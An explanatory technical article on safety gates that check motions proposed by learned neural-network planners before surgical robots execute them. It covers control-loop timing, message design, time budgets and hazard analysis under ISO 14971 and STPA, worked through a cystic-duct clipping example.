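# Safety gates between learned planners and real-time motion control in surgical robots

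## How a surgical robot moves and what a learned planner adds

A safety gate in a surgical robot is the component that controls whether a motion proposed by software reaches the instruments. Hospitals have had little need for one so far because their robots are mostly remote-controlled tools. A surgeon moves two handles, and the instruments copy the movement. In the past few years, however, research groups have trained neural networks to produce the movement, first on tissue from dead animals and lately in living animals. These networks run too slowly and irregularly to drive motors directly, and nobody can show in advance that every motion they output will be safe. Engineers therefore keep the networks separate from the software that drives the motors and put a safety gate between the two.

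### From the surgeon's hand to the instrument tip

In laparoscopic surgery, the surgeon works through cuts about a centimetre wide, using long, thin instruments and a camera called an endoscope. Each instrument enters through a trocar, a short tube in the cut. On a teleoperated robot, mechanical arms hold the instruments and the surgeon controls them from a nearby console. The best-known is the da Vinci, made by the US company Intuitive Surgical. It was used in about 3.15 million procedures worldwide in 2025, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026).

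Much of what is public about the da Vinci's inner workings comes from the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), open electronics and software that let laboratories control retired da Vinci arms. *dVRK-Si* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 40 institutions have installed it. The first-generation machine has two handles and a stereo viewer at the console, and beside the patient up to three instrument arms plus a fourth that carries the endoscope (*Automating Endoscope Motion in Robotic Surgery*). Electronics turn the movement of the handles into a digital signal, a computer scales it, and the instrument arm repeats it (*A multimodal virtual vision platform as a next-generation vision system*). Intuitive's own figure for the delay from camera sensor to viewfinder, given in *Problem Solver*, is under 16 milliseconds. This short delay lets the surgeon correct the motion by eye from moment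 to moment, and that correction is lost when software takes over the handles.

The shaft of an instrument inserted through the abdominal wall must pivot about a fixed point at the incision, called the remote centre of motion, because sliding sideways there would injure the wall. This leaves it four of six degrees of freedom: it can tilt in two directions, roll about its own axis, and move in or out. The da Vinci uses a parallelogram linkage to hold the pivot mechanically, while other robots hold it in software. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) gives the research robot MiroSurge as an example, and Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery*, use software to hold the pivot on ordinary industrial arms.

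Their controller takes the desired velocity v of the tip and the vector r from the pivot to the tip, and computes how fast the shaft must turn:

ω = (r × v) / |r|²

It then moves the robot's flange, which is outside the body, to turn the shaft about the pivot at that rate and slide it in or out as needed. Suppose the tip lies 100 mm inside the patient and should move sideways at 20 mm/s. The shaft must turn at 0.2 radians per second, and a flange 200 mm outside the incision must travel at 40 mm/s in the opposite direction.

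In live pigs, the median deviation from the pivot was 0.079 mm. Rodriguez and colleagues calculated this from joint readings and the commanded pivot, so it measures how closely the arm followed the commanded pivot, not whether the abdominal wall had shifted. The type of pivot also matters for gate design, because a software pivot constrains only commands that pass through the controller, while a mechanical pivot constrains the arm regardless of what the software commands.

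### The control loop and hard real time

The motion stack is the real-time software and electronics that turn setpoints into motor commands and enforce the robot's own limits. A setpoint is the position, velocity or force that the stack must reach in its next cycle. Each cycle, the stack reads the joint sensors, compares the readings with the setpoint, computes motor currents and sends them to the motors. On the dVRK, the joint controllers typically run at 3 kHz and the layer that converts between joint angles and tip position runs at 1 kHz, according to Chen, Deguet and colleagues in *Software Architecture of the da Vinci Research Kit*. The Raven II, another research robot for laparoscopy, also runs at 1 kHz.

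*Safety For Surgical Robotics* (Hourtash, 2009), a set of slides by an Intuitive engineer, lists the many checks a commercial motion stack already makes between sensor and motor. The software tests whether a reading is within bounds and arrived intact, then compares it with a redundant sensor and a mathematical model. It runs similar tests on the outgoing motor command. If a joint encoder stops counting, the system has to intervene within about one cycle, far faster than a person could. It cuts power to the motors, shorts them so that they resist motion, and applies the brakes. The slides are old, but it still matters that these checks cover faults in the robot, because a robot with no faults will carry out a setpoint that makes no surgical sense.

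Such a loop needs hard real time, which means that every cycle must finish by its deadline and a missed deadline counts as a fault, however good the average is. Chen and colleagues timed messages between two programs on one computer through ROS, the Robot Operating System, which many laboratories use to connect robot software. The mean delay was 244 microseconds, well within the 1-millisecond cycle of a 1 kHz loop, but the longest was 2,129 microseconds, more than two cycles. Their own framework, which can run several components one after another in a single thread, averaged 21.3 microseconds with a maximum of 115.2. The ROS test ran on a laptop processor from 2012, so the numbers have surely improved, but design matters as much as hardware. According to the dVRK's *Threads* page, when two components each run every millisecond and exchange data through queues, up to 2 milliseconds can pass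 between reading a sensor and acting on it.

A large neural network on a graphics processor normally fails this requirement even in a typical run, because one inference usually takes tens of milliseconds and the limit is one. The policy of Yee and colleagues passes camera images through a network of 85.7 million parameters and then runs a second network eight times to refine a single output. The worst case is also hard to bound, because the time a job takes on a graphics processor depends on the driver, on copying data to and from main memory, on other work running on the chip, and on a clock that slows as the chip heats up. A developer can time ten thousand runs and report the slowest, but a later run could still take longer.

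### What a learned policy puts out

Imitation learning trains a network on recordings of people doing a task. Each recording pairs what the camera showed with what the instrument did next, and training adjusts the network until its output resembles the human's. The trained network is called a policy, a function from observations to motions. Yee and colleagues fixed sensors to a surgeon's hand-held instruments during appendix removals in four live rabbits, trained a policy on 849 such recordings, and used it to control two industrial arms in four more animals.

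Their policy takes in the two latest endoscope frames, covering 0.2 seconds, and the roll, tilt and depth of each instrument. It outputs 16 future steps at 10 Hz, or 1.6 seconds of motion. This output is an action chunk, a short sequence of future motions from one inference, which the robot typically executes while the network computes the next. Chunks let a slow network feed a fast control loop. If the steps are 100 ms apart and the motion stack runs at 1 kHz, 99 of every 100 setpoints come from interpolation between the policy's outputs.

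A drawback of chunks is that their later steps are based on an increasingly old image. The observation age is the time between capturing an image and executing a motion based on it. Yee and colleagues limited this age by executing only three steps of each chunk before replanning. They also replayed the steps at 5 Hz, half the recorded rate, because the surgeon's movements had reached 110 mm/s and the robot's controller allowed only 50 mm/s.

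A policy trained by imitation can also learn a pattern that fits the recordings well but has nothing to do with tissue. Yee and colleagues left out of the policy's inputs how far the instrument's jaws were open, because with that input the policy learned to keep closing jaws that were already closing.

A policy with a memory of 0.2 seconds cannot determine whether it is time to grasp, lift or cut, so many systems add a planner that chooses the next step and leave the policy to produce the trajectory. Yee and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise four phases of the operation from video. It failed with the endoscope they used in the live animals, so the surgeon selected the phase by keypress instead. In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), whose robot clipped and cut ducts on pig gallbladders outside the body, the planner instructs the policy in ordinary language. According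 to the project page, the upper network issues either a task instruction or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and the lower network turns it into motion.

Simple limits can catch a trajectory that is jerky, too fast or out of bounds, but they can miss a wrong choice of step or target, because the robot may carry it out with a smooth, slow motion that stays within bounds.

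### Why the planner runs as a service, and what a gate is

The planner service comprises the learned networks and the software around them. It runs in a separate process or on a separate computer from the motion stack and proposes motion over a message link. The most obvious reason for this separation is that the networks need a graphics processor, and their load should not disturb the control loop. The dVRK's *Middleware* page recommends a second computer for demanding applications for this reason. *Towards Model-Free Tool Dynamic Identification and Calibration Using Multi-Layer Neural Network* describes a setup with three computers, one each for the force sensor, the ROS program and the torque controller, to guarantee the control frequency.

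Separating the planner from the motion stack also makes updates easier. A team may retrain its policy every few weeks, while any change to the motion stack requires re-verifying the code that moves the instruments. On the platform of Rodriguez and colleagues, any policy can connect as a client without changes to the rest of the system, whether the robot is real or simulated. Separation also contains faults. If the planner crashes or its graphics driver hangs, the motion stack keeps running and can still hold position or brake. The drawback is that messages between the two may arrive late, out of order or not at all. Chen and colleagues lost 4 of 27,282 messages in one ROS configuration. At 1 kHz, that rate would mean one loss about every seven seconds.

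The gate determines whether a proposed motion may become a setpoint. It can pass, alter, or reject the motion, and a rejection needs a defined fallback because the instrument may be holding tissue when the motion stops. Simple gates already exist in research systems. Rodriguez and colleagues place a "safety controller" between policy and robot to validate each action, though they do not list its checks. Yee and colleagues list the conditions for electrosurgery, which uses electric current to cut tissue. The current flows only if the policy's output exceeds a threshold, the request comes twice in a row, the jaw of the cutting instrument is closed, the system is armed, and an operator interlock permits it. The threshold and the repeated request only filter the policy's own output, while the interlock lets a person block the current.

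### Levels of autonomy

How much a gate has to catch depends partly on how much the robot does alone. In 2017, Yang and colleagues proposed a scale of autonomy in *Science Robotics* with six levels, from 0 to 5. Later reviews, such as *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, still use it. The plain definitions below follow *Palpation sensing for robotic-assisted surgery*. The counts come from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024). For that paper, Lee, Baker and colleagues searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) databases for clearances from 2015 to December 2023 and graded the robots on a closely related scale that starts at level 1.

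| Level | Name | What the robot does | FDA-cleared robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Nothing; the surgeon uses manual tools | not counted |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Aids a surgeon who stays in full control | 42 |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Performs a specific task on instruction | 4 |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Plans a task and adjusts its actions under the surgeon's oversight | 3 |
| 4 | High autonomy | Plans and executes sequences with minimal human input | 0 |
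| 5 | Full autonomy | Performs the entire procedure | 0 |

This appears to be the latest count by level, but the total has since grown beyond 49. Alexander (2025) reported clearances for two more manufacturers' robots in *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems*. The three robots at level 3 mill bone for joint replacements, position needles for prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. None handles soft tissue inside the abdomen. Only two of the 49 robots had machine learning in their FDA submissions, and they used it to help with patient registration, camera control and measurement. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that the surgeon still controls both the camera and the instruments on the da Vinci.

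Sources disagree on some of the levels in the table. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone-milling robots at level 4, because the robot cuts the bone by itself once the surgeon has approved the plan. Lee and colleagues put such a robot at level 3. They also caution that risk depends on the procedure, so a designer cannot work out what to check from the level alone. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, a technical report from the standards bodies, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, makes finer distinctions by treating separately who generates an option, who selects it, who executes it and who monitors it.

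### A running example: one clip on the cystic duct

During gallbladder removal, the surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct, the short tube that joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct. Clipping or cutting the main bile duct by mistake would seriously injure the patient. Suppose the surgeon has exposed the cystic duct and instructs a robot to clip it. The planner service proposes how to approach the duct with the clip applier, the instrument that carries and closes the clip. This is level 2 autonomy. If the planner also worked out where to clip and the surgeon only approved, it would be closer to level 3.

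The numbers are illustrative and describe no actual product.

| Quantity | Value | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Tip speed | at most 20 mm/s | sets the distances below |
| Camera | 30 Hz | one frame every 33 ms; up to 0.67 mm of travel between frames |
| Action chunk | 1 second of motion | up to 20 mm of travel |
| Arrival of new chunks | every 300 ms | 9 frames, 300 motion cycles and up to 6 mm of travel between chunks |
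| Motion loop | 1 kHz | up to 0.02 mm of travel per cycle |
| Braking | 200 mm/s² | a stop from full speed takes 100 ms and 1 mm |

These values are on the cautious side of current research, since Yee and colleagues allowed 50 mm/s and used 1.6-second chunks. But suppose the planner delivers one chunk and then stops sending them. When the next chunk fails to arrive after 300 ms, the robot still has 700 ms of motion left, which would move the clip applier another 14 mm based on an old image, whereas braking immediately would stop it within 1 mm.

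## Specifying the interface and its time budget

In the clip example, the gate can brake the instrument within 1 mm, but it first has to detect that the motion is out of date. To do that, it needs the capture time of the image used to plan the motion and a clock that agrees with the camera's. The interface, which defines what the planner service sends, in what form and how quickly, has to provide both. The Dresden research platform, whose software pivot and live-pig tests are discussed above, has most of the parts that such an interface connects.

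### From camera frame to motor on the Dresden platform

Rodriguez and colleagues use two industrial arms, one for the instrument and one for a stereo endoscope. The main task is to grasp and stretch a piece of bowel. The surgeon points at the tissue with an instrument, and the robot grasps it there and waits. Once the surgeon grips the other end, the robot pulls the bowel taut and keeps it still.

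A motion starts with a pair of endoscope images. A program called the model server collects the images and any other observations, matches them in time and forwards them to the policy through ZMQ, a messaging library. Here the policy is the client. In other systems, such as the one in *FASTER* (2026), a study of reaction times in robot policies, the policy runs as a server and answers requests from the robot. A specification should state which side starts an exchange, because a side that sends without waiting for a request can flood the other with messages.

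The policy in *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, by Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, has 53.3 million parameters and takes only the current image pair as input. It outputs a chunk of small displacements of the instrument tip, in camera coordinates, and commands to open or close the grasper. It runs at 27 Hz on one graphics processor, or about 37 ms per inference. Two larger general-purpose models, π0.5 and SmolVLA, ran at 10 Hz and 3.3 Hz, and neither completed the task in 20 attempts.

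The policy's output returns to the model server, which also runs the platform's safety check, and then goes to the robot controller. For each degree of freedom, the controller's profiler fits a fifth-order polynomial that starts from the current position, velocity and acceleration and reaches the target after a time d, normally 0.5 seconds. If the motion would exceed the limits on acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), the profiler lengthens d. The pivot equations then convert the tip velocity into a flange velocity, and the arm's own electronics drive the motors.

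The profiler makes the motion smooth but also late. From rest, such a polynomial covers only 6% of the distance in the first 100 ms and half of it after 250 ms. The lag remains when new targets keep arriving. If every polynomial ends at rest, the jerk at its start is

j = 60e/d³ − 36v/d² − 9a/d

where e is the distance still to go, v the velocity and a the acceleration. When the tip follows a target that moves at a steady speed, j and a are both zero, which leaves e = 0.6·v·d. At 20 mm/s and with d at 0.5 seconds, the tip trails its target by about 6 mm, or 300 ms. A team that times only the network and the link would miss this delay.

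This chain can span several machines, so Rodriguez and colleagues synchronise the clocks with the Precision Time Protocol, a standard method for networked computers. The machine that runs the robot controller provides the reference time, which is a sensible choice for a gate because it puts every timestamp on the clock that governs the motion. Rodriguez and colleagues do not report the delay of the ZMQ link, so anyone who adopts the design has to measure it.

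Mazza and colleagues also report that the policy succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts in a phantom, an artificial model of the abdomen, under conditions as close as possible to those of training. *LAR-MoE* (2026), which uses this result as a baseline, also lists it under a bowel phantom. When Mazza and colleagues changed the lighting, the camera angle or the grasping site, or hid part of the bowel, the policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. It succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts on pig bowel outside the body. They show only selected examples from live pigs, and they attribute failed grasps there to the policy's lack of depth information.

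The live-pig figures from Rodriguez and colleagues describe how well the platform's arm held the pivot and how smoothly its tip moved. They calculated both from the task's recorded dataset, which operators collected by teleoperation. The controller log has a sample about every 2 ms, but they reduced the tip velocity to five samples a second to calculate smoothness. A jolt of a few milliseconds, such as a bad join between two chunks, would hardly show at that rate.

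### What may cross the boundary

The Dresden policy sends short displacements, but a planner could send anything from the name of a surgical step to a stream of setpoints. In 2020, Su, Munawar and colleagues, in *Collaborative Robotics Toolkit (CRTK)*, proposed a common set of commands for the dVRK and the Raven II. CRTK has three levels of motion command, which differ in how much the robot works out for itself:

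- `servo` sends a setpoint directly to the low-level controller. The sender has to keep up with the control loop, or nearly so.
- `interpolate` is for a sender that is slower or less reliable. The robot fills in the positions between commands, which smooths the motion and adds some delay.
- `move` gives a destination, and the robot plans the whole trajectory to it.

Two letters after the level give the type of coordinates and the quantity. `servo_cp`, for example, sets a Cartesian position, and `move_jp` sets joint positions. The three levels cover most of what a planner might send for the clip:

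| What the planner sends | Example | CRTK level | What determines the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named step | "Approach the cystic duct" | none | software below the planner |
| Target pose | a tip position and orientation beside the duct | `move` | the robot's trajectory generator |
| Trajectory | one second of timed tip positions | `interpolate`, step by step | the planner, with interpolation between steps |
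| Direct setpoint | the next tip position, every millisecond | `servo` | the planner |

A named step is the easiest message to check because the gate can compare it with a short list. Other software still has to find the duct and plan a path. In SRT-H, that software is a second neural network. The plain-language instructions go to this network and never reach the boundary with the motion stack, so the gate would have to check the second network's output.

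When the gate receives a target pose, it needs to check the motion to that pose as well as the pose itself. Equal steps in joint angle do not generally move the tip in a straight line, so `move_jp` could take the tip through tissue between two safe positions. The tip could also move too fast. A Dresden-style profile that covers 20 mm in 0.5 seconds from rest would peak at 75 mm/s unless the acceleration or jerk limit lengthened it. The gate should check the trajectory that the motion stack generates, or the stack should limit speed itself. CRTK also has no way to specify the speed at the destination. Current implementations take it as zero, so the robot stops at every point in a chain of `move` commands.

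Direct setpoints give the planner the most freedom but provide the gate with the least information. At 1 kHz, each setpoint moves the tip by at most 0.02 mm, and the gate has under a millisecond to judge it with no information about where the motion is heading. Su and colleagues write that a robot should respond to `servo` as fast as possible, "preferably after performing some safety checks". Even ordinary software can have trouble keeping up with this rate. *Efficient Data-driven Joint-level Calibration of Cable-driven Surgical Robots* (2024) describes a Python controller for the Raven II that reaches about 500 Hz, while the robot's own interface runs at 1,000 Hz. The controller scales every command by a factor that it recomputes in each loop. Incremental commands need some correction of this kind because the same increment sent at half the rate produces half the speed.

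A trajectory suits the clip example best because the gate can check a whole second of motion before the tip moves, and every step has a time attached. CRTK has no command for a whole trajectory, so some program must hold the chunk and send its steps to the robot one at a time. If this program runs beside the planner, a crash there ends the motion, but every step must cross the network, where any delay disturbs the movement. If it runs beside the motion stack, the movement stays regular but continues after a crash on the planner's side until the chunk runs out or the gate stops it.

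An interface for clipping should keep the arm and jaw commands together until they reach the gate, because with two independent messages the jaws could close before the tip has reached the duct. CRTK treats the gripper as a device with its own commands. Surgical Robotics AI's *ros2 api*, which lists the commands that its real and simulated dVRK arms accept, also separates jaw commands from arm commands. The Dresden policy outputs both together at each step.

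CRTK also defines four operating states. In DISABLED the motors have no power. In ENABLED the robot can move. In PAUSED the motors have power but the robot stays still, and in FAULT the robot has cut the power after detecting a fault itself. No command puts a robot into FAULT, so a gate that detects a bad proposal can send only `pause` or `disable`. Only `resume` takes the robot from PAUSED back to ENABLED; `enable` has no effect there. The planner service should therefore have no access to `resume`, or it could undo the gate's pause.

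CRTK recommends that a robot's status queries report it as busy during `move` commands but not during `servo` or `interpolate` commands. A gate that used this flag to detect motion would therefore miss any streamed trajectory. The dVRK adds a signal that indicates whether the last `move` command was completed successfully.

### The time budget

The observation age at any moment is the sum of the delays up to the start of the chunk plus the time for which the robot has been using the chunk:

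age = frame interval + transport + inference + return + time in use

In the running example, the planner takes the newest frame, which may already be 33 ms old. Sending it to the planner's computer takes 20 ms, inference 120 ms and the return trip 10 ms. The robot then uses the chunk for 300 ms until the next one arrives.

| Stage | Time | Observation age at its end | Possible travel at 20 mm/s |
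|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the newest frame | up to 33 ms | 33 ms | 0.7 mm |
| Transport to the planner | 20 ms | 53 ms | 1.1 mm |
| Inference | 120 ms | 173 ms | 3.5 mm |
| Return to the gate | 10 ms | 183 ms | 3.7 mm |
| Use of the chunk | up to 300 ms | 483 ms | 9.7 mm |

The tip can travel 9.7 mm after the image is taken, but the error in the clip's position depends on how far the tissue has moved in that time. A motion planned from an old image is still correct if nothing has changed. If breathing shifts the duct at 5 mm/s, the target could be 2.4 mm away from where the image showed it.

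The longest delay in the table, 62% of the total, comes from using the chunk. Halving the inference time would save 60 ms, while replacing chunks every 150 ms would save 150 ms and reduce the distance to 6.7 mm, if the planner can keep up. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) quotes an inference time of 321 ms for OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, even after other researchers had optimised it for speed. With that model in the clip example, a new chunk could arrive every 321 ms at best, and the observation age would reach 705 ms, equivalent to 14 mm. The same paper quotes 13 ms of network delay for another model, π0, over a wired connection in perfect conditions, so the 30 ms in the example is plausible for a local link.

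Designers should include worst cases as well as typical values in such a table. A single inference of 250 ms would keep the previous chunk in use for another 130 ms, until the image it was based on was 613 ms old.

Published delays may also cover only some of the rows. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026), for instance, counts inference and network time but leaves out the observation delay. Cameras need time to expose and process a frame, and software often timestamps the frame only when it reaches the computer. To measure this delay, an engineer can have the motion computer switch on a light in front of the endoscope and then look for the first frame in which the light appears. The example leaves out both the observation delay and the delay from a profiler like the one in Dresden, which could add about 300 ms before the tip follows.

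### What each message must contain

CRTK's *General concepts* page lists four parts of a joint position command: a timestamp, a coordinate frame, the joint names and the positions. The robot needs only the positions, and the specification marks the other three as "not used but recommended". Whichever command arrives last takes effect. This can work for teleoperation, where the surgeon watches the instrument and corrects it. With a planner, a delayed message could replace a newer one, and the robot would carry out the older command without reporting an error. The specification includes no expiry, sequence number or model version, so the designer of a gate has to add them.

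| Field | Contents | Fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Observation timestamp | when the camera captured the image | a new message that contains an old plan |
| Expiry | the latest time at which a step may start | a chunk that keeps running after the planner has stopped |
| Sequence number | a count that rises by one with each message | lost, repeated or reordered messages |
| Coordinate frame | the frame's name and the camera's pose at capture | a correct position in the wrong frame, or one that a camera movement has shifted |
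| Model version | an identifier for the network and its settings | a policy other than the one the team tested |
| Step spacing | the time between two steps | the right path at the wrong speed |

The chunk's timestamp has to be the time the image was captured. A common mistake is to stamp the chunk when it leaves the planner, which leaves out the delay since capture (173 ms in the example).

The gate must check the expiry before every step, because a check made only on arrival would pass at 183 ms and leave the following second of motion unchecked. Suppose the steps expire 550 ms after capture. If the next chunk fails to arrive, the robot continues for 67 ms beyond the usual 483 ms and then brakes. It travels 2.3 mm in all, instead of the 14 mm it would cover if it finished the chunk. However, the slow inference of 250 ms would also trigger a stop, although nothing had failed. A stricter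 limit shortens the travel after a failure but interrupts the surgeon more often.

Sequence numbers matter most when a planner sends displacements. If a displacement is lost, the tip stays off by that amount, and if one arrives twice, the tip repeats the movement. With absolute positions, the next message corrects the error. Messages can be lost even inside a single computer, as four were in the ROS test by Chen and colleagues.

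Coordinate frame errors are easy to make because a position in the wrong frame looks like any other position. On the dVRK, CRTK offers the tip pose relative to the camera under one name and relative to the arm's pivot under another, in the same format. Camera movement causes a subtler error. Suppose the duct lies 100 mm in front of the endoscope, and the endoscope turns by 10 degrees after capturing the image. If the software converts the planned position using the camera's new pose, the target ends up 17 mm from the duct. The conversion has to use the camera's pose at the time of capture, so the message should contain that pose or the gate should keep a short history of camera poses.

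The model version should cover the image cropping and scaling settings as well as the network's weights, because the same weights produce different motion if those settings change. A restart after a crash could also load an outdated file. The time between steps matters because positions alone do not determine speed. Yee and colleagues, for example, slowed their robot by replaying the same steps at a lower rate.

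The planner service fills in all of these fields, so a fault there can make them wrong. The gate therefore needs its own clock, maximum age and list of approved versions to check them against.

### Queues and clock errors

A planner that processes every frame in order builds up a queue if it is even slightly slower than the camera. At 27 inferences a second and 30 frames a second, the age of the frame being processed grows by a tenth of a second every second, so after a minute the planner is working on images that are six seconds old. In the clip example, with 120 ms per inference, it would fall that far behind in less than nine seconds. Each inference still takes its normal time, so a monitor that measures only inference time would not detect the fault. In the logs, the fault appears as an observation age that rises in a straight line. Keeping only the newest frame and discarding the rest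 prevents the queue.

A queue can also form on the robot's side if the software appends new chunks to old ones instead of replacing them. A new chunk adds one second of motion every 300 ms, so the backlog grows by 700 ms each time. After ten chunks, the robot has seven seconds of motion waiting and would keep moving for that long after the planner stopped. To reveal the backlog, the log should record the number of waiting steps and each executed step's sequence number and capture, arrival and execution times.

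Clock errors distort the observation age. If the camera computer's clock runs 200 ms ahead of the motion computer's, a motion that is 483 ms old appears to be 283 ms old and passes the check. If the clock runs 200 ms behind, the gate rejects good motions. Clocks also drift, and a quartz clock that is off by 50 parts per million gains or loses 180 ms in an hour, well within the length of an operation. In the logs, drift appears as a slow rise or fall in the age of all messages, and a clock correction appears as a step. A negative age proves there is a clock error, because a message can't arrive before its image exists.

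Clock drift and a growing queue can look similar in the age column, but a queue adds whole seconds within minutes, while drift takes hours. Round-trip time also distinguishes them, because a queue lengthens it and a clock error does not. To measure it, the motion computer sends a numbered request, the planner returns the number with its reply, and the motion computer times the exchange on its own clock.

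### Joining chunks without a jump

The budget assumes asynchronous inference, in which the planner computes the next chunk while the robot executes the current one. With synchronous inference, the robot in the example would stand still for about 150 ms while waiting for each new chunk. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* notes that synchronous inference avoids these pauses only if it takes less than one controller step, which is almost never possible. According to *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, if inference takes d steps, the planner must start at step j − d to switch chunks at step j. If the steps in the clip example are 50 ms apart and the round trip takes 150 ms, the planner must start at step 3 to switch at step 6.

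*VLASH* (2025) describes the mismatch that asynchronous inference creates. The policy plans K steps for the interval from t to t + K, but a delay of Δ steps means the robot executes them from t + Δ to t + Δ + K. In the clip example, the tip may have moved 3.7 mm between the image and the arrival of the chunk. If the chunk contains absolute positions and begins where the tip was at capture, the first setpoint requires a backward jump of 3.7 mm. That is about 180 times the distance the speed limit allows in one cycle, so a simple limit on the change between setpoints would catch it. If the chunk contains displacements, the robot repeats the 3.7 mm it has already covered and overshoots, even though each setpoint looks normal.

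In the simplest repair, the software uses the observation timestamp to drop the steps whose time has already passed and begins with the one due now. This shortens the chunk from 1,000 ms to 817 ms, and after 300 ms of use only 517 ms remain. *VLASH* goes further and gives the policy the position the robot will have reached when the new chunk starts, which it calculates by adding the pending steps to the current position.

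Even a chunk with the right starting point can take a different route from the previous one. One might approach the duct from the left and the next from the right, and averaging the two would send the instrument straight into the duct. Real-time chunking addresses this by having the network generate each new chunk as a continuation of the steps the robot will execute during inference. Poor joins show up in the logs as spikes in acceleration or jerk when the sequence number changes.

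A smooth join between chunks does not make the image any newer, however. *FASTER* criticizes earlier work for mostly improving this transition and neglecting how quickly the robot reacts to a change. Results in *πR²* (2026), which compares three methods at three increasing delays, support the distinction. The success rate of plain asynchronous inference fell from 33% to 29% and then 22%. A version of real-time chunking applied during training fell from 36% to 32% and then 19%, so at the longest delay it did no better than the plain method. The policy introduced in *πR²* stayed at 43%, 42% and 45%. It processes joint readings separately from the slower images, so recent information about the arm reaches the output quickly. This makes its effective delay per call a seventh of the other two methods' delay, which explains at least part of its advantage.

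These studies concern general manipulation, and the last result may transfer poorly to soft tissue, because joint readings give the current position of the clip applier but only the camera can show that the duct has moved. Smoother joins between chunks could also make it harder for the gate to detect a chunk that comes from an old image, since a visible jump is often the first sign of one. If real-time chunking removes the jump, the gate has to rely on the observation timestamp.

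## From hazards and standards to requirements on the gate

A well-specified message gives the gate a motion's age, its planned path and the model that produced it. The team still has to decide which motions the gate should refuse. A limit of 550 ms or 20 mm/s is only useful if it prevents some injury, and a reviewer will want to see which one. Medical device manufacturers link each limit to an injury through risk management under ISO 14971, and several other standards constrain how they build the gate.

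### From a hazard to a requirement

ISO 14971 (third edition, 2019) distinguishes between a hazard, a hazardous situation and harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as closing jaws. In a hazardous situation, the hazard can reach a person, as when the jaws are open around the main bile duct. Harm is the injury. A sequence of events leads from the hazard to the hazardous situation and then to harm, and a gate works by interrupting that sequence. In the clip example, glare on wet tissue might hide the cystic duct, the policy might direct the instrument to the main bile duct instead, the gate might allow the motion, and the surgeon might notice too late.

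Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability, which engineers often split into two factors:

P(harm) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability of the hazardous situation, and P₂ is the probability that it leads to harm. As an invented example, suppose the policy heads for the wrong duct in 1 of 200 clips, and the gate and the surgeon together miss 1 in 50 of these errors. P₁ is then 1 in 10,000. If four in five of these situations injure the patient, P₂ is 0.8 and the robot causes an average of one injury per 12,500 clips. ISO 14971 does not specify an acceptable injury rate, so the manufacturer has to set its own criteria before the analysis and justify them.

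If the risk is too high, the manufacturer has to consider remedies in a fixed order. It should first change the design so that the hazard cannot arise, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training. For example, a robot is safer by design if it holds no clip until the surgeon has confirmed the site, while a gate is a protective measure. The manufacturer must also verify that each measure works and check whether it creates new hazards. A gate does, because stopping the robot at the wrong moment can injure the patient.

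### Listing the unsafe commands

A learned planner can run exactly as designed and still propose a harmful motion, so looking for hazards by asking how each component could break, as many engineers do, is of limited use. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT, starts from the commands instead. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which uses it for a robot that assists in breast imaging, STPA addresses accidents in which every component works correctly but their interaction is unsafe.

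*Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) describes the procedure for remote-controlled surgical robots. The analysts draw the system as a hierarchy of control loops, in which each level constrains the one below and receives feedback from it. They then look for ways each command could be unsafe. A command can be missing when needed, cause harm when given, come too early, too late or out of order, last too long, or end too soon. For each unsafe command, they look for causes in the controller's inputs, algorithm, process model, outputs and feedback.

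In the clip example, the planner service is a controller, the robot and tissue are the process it controls, and the endoscope provides feedback. A motion command can cause harm by moving the robot to the wrong place or by moving it too fast, so the table below lists these separately. It also includes two faults outside the planner. The limits are illustrative, as in the rest of the example.

| Unsafe command or fault | With the clip applier | Assigned to | Requirement |
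|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong place (geometric) | The path runs through the liver | Gate | Refuse a path that enters a no-go zone or its margin |
| Wrong place (anatomical) | A smooth path ends at the main bile duct | Surgeon and gate | The surgeon marks the site; the gate refuses to close the jaws more than 3 mm from the mark |
| Wrong time | The duct has moved since the camera captured the image | Gate | Start no step later than 550 ms after capture |
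| Wrong order | The jaws close before they surround the duct | Gate | Allow closing only once the tip is at the site |
| Too fast | The steps imply a speed of 50 mm/s | Gate, with the motion stack as backup | The gate limits speed to 20 mm/s; the stack brakes above 25 mm/s |
| Too long | The planner crashes and its last chunk keeps running | Gate | Brake when the steps expire |
| Too long, in contact | The tip keeps pushing against the duct | Motion stack | Stop when the estimated force exceeds a limit |
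| Not given when needed | Bleeding starts and the planner does not withdraw the instrument | Surgeon | The surgeon can take over at any time, including after a refusal |
| Gate fault | The gate hangs and sends nothing | Motion stack | Brake after 10 ms without a message from the gate |
| Robot fault | A joint encoder stops counting | Motion stack | Cut motor power and brake within about one cycle |

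The motion stack handles faults that its own sensors reveal within a few cycles, whatever the plan. The gate handles faults that depend on the plan, such as the use of an old image or a path that ends in the wrong place. The surgeon handles decisions that require judgement about the tissue. The surgeon also handles necessary motions that the planner fails to propose, such as withdrawing the instrument, because the gate can only act on proposed motions.

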